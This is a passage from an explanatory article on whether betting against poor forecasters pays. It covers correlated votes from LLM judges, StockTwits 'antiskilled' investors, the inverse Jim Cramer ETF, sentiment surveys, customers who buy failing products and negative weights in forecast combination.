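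Repeated votes from one judge are even less informative. When Yang and colleagues took a majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on the difficult pairs, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. If the votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 43%, because majority voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. But the errors in the Qwen models' repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes were nearly copies of the first.

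Different judges make some different mistakes. For about 99% of the runs in Sun and colleagues' tests, at least one judge in the pool was right. But the votes didn't show which judges were right, and a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

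## Betting against bad forecasters

Investors can eventually compare every forecast with what happened, so they can check whether a forecaster who was usually wrong last year is still usually wrong this year. Those who bet against the forecaster gain or lose money depending on the answer.

### Stock pickers with negative skill

*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 29,000 people who posted investment ideas on the social network StockTwits between July 2013 and January 2017. The data include 72 million posts, which Bloomberg's software had classified as positive, negative or neutral about a stock. The study calculated each stock's abnormal return over the 20 trading days after a post, about a month. The abnormal return is the part not explained by the stock's exposure to the whole market and four other common factors, such as company size. A user scored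 a gain when a stock did abnormally well after a positive post or abnormally badly after a negative one. Each user's average score is called their measured alpha, and it averaged −0.67% a month across all users.

Much of any one user's measured alpha is luck. The median was −0.37%, but the median standard error was 2.86 percentage points. To separate skill from luck, Kakhbod and colleagues used a mixture model, which puts each user in one of three groups. Skilled users have a true alpha above zero, unskilled users exactly zero, and "antiskilled" users below zero. The model assumes that within the skilled and antiskilled groups, alphas near zero are more common than alphas far from it. It then adds luck to each true alpha, with a spread equal to that user's standard error. A program finds the group sizes and average alphas that make all users' measured alphas most probable.

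By this method, 28% of users were skilled, 17% were unskilled and 55% were antiskilled. Following the skilled users' advice earned abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month, and following the antiskilled users' advice lost 2.3%. Much of that loss came from about 9% of all users, whose true alpha averaged near −9% a month, while the other antiskilled users averaged about −1.2%.

The model describes the crowd better than it classifies individual users. For a user with a measured alpha of −3% and the median standard error, the published estimates imply a 68% chance of being antiskilled and a 15% chance of being skilled. In slides from January 2025, Kakhbod and colleagues classified fewer than 5% of users as unambiguously antiskilled.

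The split also depends on modelling choices. In the main version, the researchers describe the alphas on each side of zero with two curves, and they also tried several alternatives.

| Model | Unskilled | Antiskilled |
|---|---|---|
| One curve on each side | 56% | 27% |
| Two curves on each side (main version) | 17% | 55% |
| Three curves on each side | 0% | 65% |
| Two curves, returns over one day instead of 20 | 54% | 28% |

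The one-curve model fits the data clearly worse than the main model, but the three-curve model fits about as well. The models differ mostly on users whose alpha is slightly below zero, and nobody could make much money by betting against them. Luck may also play a larger part than the model assumes. If someone praises the same stock every day for a week, the five 20-day returns overlap, so the record looks more certain than it is unless the standard errors allow for the overlap.

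The antiskilled users tended to praise stocks that had just risen, often shortly before prices fell back. This habit could connect their errors to the truth, a connection Yudkowsky thought foolish people usually lack. But return chasing explains little by itself, since a user who did it in every post would be only about 3 percentage points more likely to be antiskilled than one who never did.

### What a contrarian would have earned

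In the best-known result, betting against the antiskilled users earned 1.2% a month. Kakhbod and colleagues reported this in a March 2024 draft, where they picked the tenth of users with the worst estimated alphas before 2016 and tracked the stocks those users mentioned during 2016. Selecting the worst of many users probably caught some who were just unlucky, but testing them on later posts prevents that luck from inflating the result.

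| Return over 20 trading days in 2016 | Stocks they praised | Stocks they criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | +2.16% | +2.00% |
| Adjusted for the market | −0.03% | −0.11% |
| Adjusted for all five factors | −1.24% | −1.05% |

The 1.2% is the gain from betting against the stocks these users praised, after adjusting for all five factors. An investor bets against a stock by selling it short, or borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price. The praised stocks rose by 2.16%, so an investor who only sold them short would have lost money. Offsetting the market's rise would have brought the result to about zero, and earning the 1.2% required offsetting the other four factors too.

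The stocks that these users criticised did almost as badly as those they praised. Someone who inverted all their advice would have gained 1.24% by betting against the praised stocks and lost 1.05% by buying the criticised ones, for a combined 0.19% on equal bets. A mention by these users predicted a poor return, and whether they liked the stock made almost no difference, so their posts were useful information but not a reversed signal.

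Even the 1.24% is uncertain. The test starts a new 20-day period every trading day, but a year contains fewer than 13 such periods that don't overlap. The draft describes standard errors that allow for uneven volatility but doesn't mention a correction for overlap. If daily returns are independent, ignoring the overlap makes standard errors about 4.5 times too small. With that correction, −1.24% would be about one standard error from zero.

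Users' skill also persisted only weakly. In the same draft, a difference of one percentage point in expected alpha before 2016 corresponded to a difference of only 0.09 points afterwards. On that estimate, a user at −5% in the first period would be at about −0.74% in the second, compared with −0.29% for a user who started at zero. The December 2024 version instead compares estimates from the first year with estimates from the whole period, which includes that year, so some agreement is automatic.

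The calculation leaves out trading costs. The contrarian has to replace the portfolio about every 20 trading days and pay a fee to borrow the shares. The next table shows how much of the 1.24% would remain under illustrative costs.

| Stocks sold short | Cost of trading | Annual borrowing fee | Fee for 20 days | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and easy to borrow | 0.10% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 1.12% |
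| Small | 0.60% | 5% | 0.40% | 0.24% |
| Small and hard to borrow | 1.00% | 20% | 1.59% | −1.35% |

Offsetting the five factors would cost more. The higher costs may also be more relevant, because Kakhbod and colleagues found that users who praised hard-to-short stocks were more likely to be antiskilled.

The December 2024 version leaves out the contrarian test, and the abstract Kakhbod and colleagues published in 2025 doesn't mention a contrarian return. Even a real effect might shrink once investors knew about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that returns from 97 published predictors of stock returns were 58% lower after publication.

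### The Jim Cramer funds

Jim Cramer, the host of the CNBC programme *Mad Money*, is the subject of a long-running joke that investors should do the opposite of what he says. In 2022 fund manager Matthew Tuttle proposed a fund that would do so. Hetzner (2022), in *You can bet against Jim Cramer with a new ETF*, quotes its plan to short the stocks Cramer recommended and buy those he was negative about. Tuttle launched the fund in March 2023, along with a second one that followed Cramer's picks.

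The fund that followed Jim Cramer's picks and the fund that bet against them both did badly. Roth (2023), in *Allan Roth*, compared them in late August, shortly before the fund that followed him closed. The inverse fund's losses had grown by January 2024, when *Inverse Jim Cramer ETF Shuttered* (2024) reported its closure.

| From March 2023 to | Follow fund | Inverse fund | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
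| 28 August 2023 | +2.1% | −3.5% | +10.7% (all US stocks) |
| Late January 2024 | closed | −15% | +25% (S&P 500) |

Both funds could trail the market because stock prices were rising generally. Cramer's picks did worse than the average stock, but they still rose, so selling them short lost money. An investor who put $100 into the whole market for every $100 of the follow fund's stocks they sold short would have gained about $8.60 by late August, before costs. That investor would have been betting that Cramer's picks would do worse than average, whereas the inverse fund at first bet mostly that they would fall. Tuttle later bought some stocks that Cramer advised selling, and by August the inverse fund was about 80% short and 20% long.

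Costs reduced both funds' returns, which added up to −1.4 percentage points over six months. If the funds had held exactly opposite positions, their returns would have roughly cancelled out before costs. Roth gives a stated fee of 1.20% a year and an actual fee of about 0.95%, so the two funds' fees explain most of the combined loss, although their holdings were not exact opposites.

Six months of poor results are also weak evidence about Cramer's skill. Each fund held fewer than 30 stocks, and Roth points out that a handful of companies usually produce most of the market's gains. A small portfolio picked at random will probably miss them and trail the market, which makes an ordinary stock picker look worse than chance. If the gap between such a portfolio and the market has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year, a shortfall of 8.6 points in six months is only about 1.2 standard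 deviations.

Cramer's longer record is close to average. Hartley and Olson (2016) found that a portfolio he ran for charity returned about 65% between 2001 and early 2016, when the S&P 500 returned about 70%. The portfolio trailed the index by roughly 0.2% a year, much less than the inverse fund's fee.

His reputation rests on memorable mistakes, such as telling viewers not to pull their money out of Bear Stearns days before the bank collapsed. Someone who makes thousands of calls will make some spectacular mistakes even if most of the calls are about as good as chance. The number of calls also gives a contrarian more discretion. Suppose he recommends a stock at $100, tells viewers to take profits at $120, and the stock then drops to $90. An investor who sells short at $100 loses $20 a share by closing the bet at $120, but gains $10 by holding until the price reaches $90. *Inverse Jim Cramer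 ETF Shuttered* describes the fund's choices about which calls to oppose, and for how long, as subjective. The fund's results therefore partly reflect Tuttle's judgement.

Some evidence suggests that Cramer's recommendations contain a contrary signal, but it is hard to exploit. *Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2012) found that the stocks he recommended jumped overnight and lost that gain over the following months. The pattern was strongest in small, hard-to-trade stocks, which cost the most to sell short.

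Betting against poor investment advice from online influencers can lose money. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?*, the median portfolio that followed influencers' recommendations trailed the S&P 500 by 43 percentage points. If the index had gained 60%, that portfolio would have gained 17%, and selling it short would have lost money.

In one test, betting against the recommendations of stock-picking YouTubers from 2018 to mid-2024 would have beaten the market, returning 17.9% a year compared with 11.3% for the S&P 500. But it would have earned less than the index for each unit of risk. Buying the stocks the YouTubers recommended would have returned 9.7% a year, so their picks didn't generally fall, and the gain from betting against them must have depended on timing or on the stocks they advised selling.

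### Investor surveys as contrary indicators

Some investors bet against the mood of a whole group. Since 1987 the American Association of Individual Investors has asked its members every week whether they expect stocks to rise, fall or stay about the same over the next six months. Many traders treat widespread optimism as a warning.

Fisher and Statman (2000), in *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns*, compared this survey with the views of newsletter writers and Wall Street strategists. For all three groups, greater optimism tended to precede lower returns, though the relationship was statistically significant only for individual investors and strategists. It was also weak, leaving most of the variation in monthly returns unexplained.

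*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) analysed six sources of survey data from 1963 to 2011. Investors expected higher returns after the market rose, but actual returns then tended to be lower. Kakhbod and colleagues found a similar pattern on StockTwits.

Stocks can rise after investors are optimistic even if optimism and later returns are negatively correlated. Suppose that optimistic and pessimistic surveys are equally common, that stocks return 15% on average in the year after a pessimistic survey and 5% after an optimistic one, and that cash earns 3%.

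| Strategy | Average yearly return |
|---|---|
| Always hold stocks | 10% |
| Hold stocks after pessimism, cash after optimism | 9% |
| Hold stocks after pessimism, sell them short after optimism | 5% |
| Hold 150% in stocks after pessimism (borrowing at 3%), 50% after optimism | 12.5% |

The survey is a strong contrary indicator in this example, but fully inverting it halves the investor's return because stocks usually rise whatever the survey shows. The investor can profit from the survey by using it to adjust the size of a holding instead of switching between betting on stocks and betting against them.

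A real effect of this size would also be hard to confirm, because 24 years of surveys provide only 24 separate yearly returns. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, the difference in average return between 12 optimistic years and 12 pessimistic ones has a standard error of about 7 points. A true gap of 10 points would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

Later research shows that whether forecasts of stock returns tend to point the wrong way depends on who makes them. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), in *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios*, examined the published forecasts of large asset managers. These managers expected higher returns when stocks were cheap relative to company earnings, which is when returns have tended to be higher. Reversing their forecasts because surveys of individual investors had pointed the wrong way would have tended to make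 the forecasts worse.

### Customers who buy products that fail

Customers' early purchases are another kind of forecast for retailers, and usually suggest that a new product will succeed. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that some customers' purchases suggest it will fail. They counted a product as a success if the retail chain they studied still sold it three years after launch. About 40% of new products met this standard.

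The researchers used one set of new products to find customers who often bought failures, then tested whether those customers' purchases predicted the fate of other products. When these customers' share of a product's early sales rose from 25% to 50%, its chance of success fell by 31%, which for a product with an average chance of success means a drop from 40% to about 28%. Repeat purchases by these customers were an even worse sign, since they show a taste for a product most people don't want, while someone who buys it only once may dislike it.

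*The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure* (Simester, Tucker and Yang, 2019) extended the original finding. It identified postal areas where many households bought products that failed, and found that people there also bought unpopular products from a different retailer and gave more often to congressional candidates who lost. Their houses also gained less value than houses elsewhere. These results show that the pattern extends beyond one chain, though they aren't an independent replication because Simester and Tucker had also worked on the original study.

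These customers' purchases reflect their own tastes and become misleading only when a retailer treats them as forecasts of what everyone else will like. A retailer can't fully invert the signal by stocking whatever these customers don't buy, because most customers ignore most new products, good or bad, so not buying reveals little. A retailer who dropped every product popular with these customers would also discard some successes, more than a quarter of the products in the example above.

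### Negative weights without negative skill

When analysts combine numerical forecasts, such as predictions of inflation or temperature, the formula for the best combination sometimes gives a forecaster a negative weight. This can happen even to a forecaster who is right more often than chance, if they share errors with a better one. In a weighted vote, by contrast, a voter receives a negative weight for usually being wrong.

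Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. Suppose that neither forecast is too high or too low on average, that the weights add up to 1, and that the forecasts' errors have standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. The weight on the second forecast is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This weight is negative when ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂, so a forecaster whose errors are twice as large as a colleague's gets a negative weight if the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is above 0.5.

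Suppose that Greta and Hugo predict tomorrow's temperature from the same weather model. Greta's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, Hugo's have one of 2 degrees, and the correlation is 0.8. The formula gives Hugo a weight of −1/3 and Greta a weight of 4/3. If Greta predicts 22 degrees and Hugo predicts 25, the combined forecast is

(4/3) × 22 − (1/3) × 25 = 21 degrees

The result is lower than both forecasts because of their shared mistake. When the weather model runs too warm, Greta's forecast is too high, and Hugo's is usually too high by more. So when Hugo's forecast is well above Greta's, it suggests that both are too high. Subtracting a third of the difference from Greta's forecast reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 degree to 0.89.

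Hugo is still a good forecaster. If temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees and his errors are unrelated to them, his forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with the actual temperature. Anyone who had only his forecasts should follow them rather than predict the opposite. His forecast gets a negative weight only because Greta's is also available.

The benefit also depends on knowing how strongly the errors are correlated. If the true correlation were 0.3, the same weights would give errors with a standard deviation of 1.30 degrees, which is worse than Greta's forecast alone. The best weight for Hugo's forecast would then be slightly positive.

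In practice, analysts have to estimate the weights from past errors, and the estimates are least reliable when the forecasts are similar. Suppose Hugo's errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 degrees instead of 2, and their correlation with Greta's is 0.95. The best weight on his forecast is about −0.38, but using it reduces the mean squared error by less than 2%. An analyst who estimates the weight from 20 past forecasts will get a positive number more than a quarter of the time. On average, the combination using the estimated weight will have a mean squared error about 4% higher than Greta's forecast alone.

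This helps explain the long-standing puzzle of why a simple average of economic forecasts often does better than supposedly optimal weights. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) compared many ways to combine forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found few that reliably beat the average. Many analysts therefore set negative weights to zero. Jagannathan and Ma (2003) found a similar benefit in investment portfolios. Forbidding short positions limits the damage from estimation errors, so it can reduce risk even if the true best portfolio includes short positions.

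Setting every negative weight to zero isn't always best either. *Too Similar to Combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) found that negative weights mostly arise when forecasts are highly correlated and similar in accuracy, which is when the estimates are least stable. It proposed limiting the weights at a threshold chosen from the data, which may allow some negative weights. On the European Central Bank's survey, this reduced errors by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment, compared with a simple average.

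An analyst who finds a negative weight can check what it means by correlating that forecaster's predictions alone with the outcomes. If the correlation is positive, as it is for Hugo, the negative weight makes sense only for that set of forecasters, and the analyst has to re-estimate it whenever another forecaster joins or leaves.
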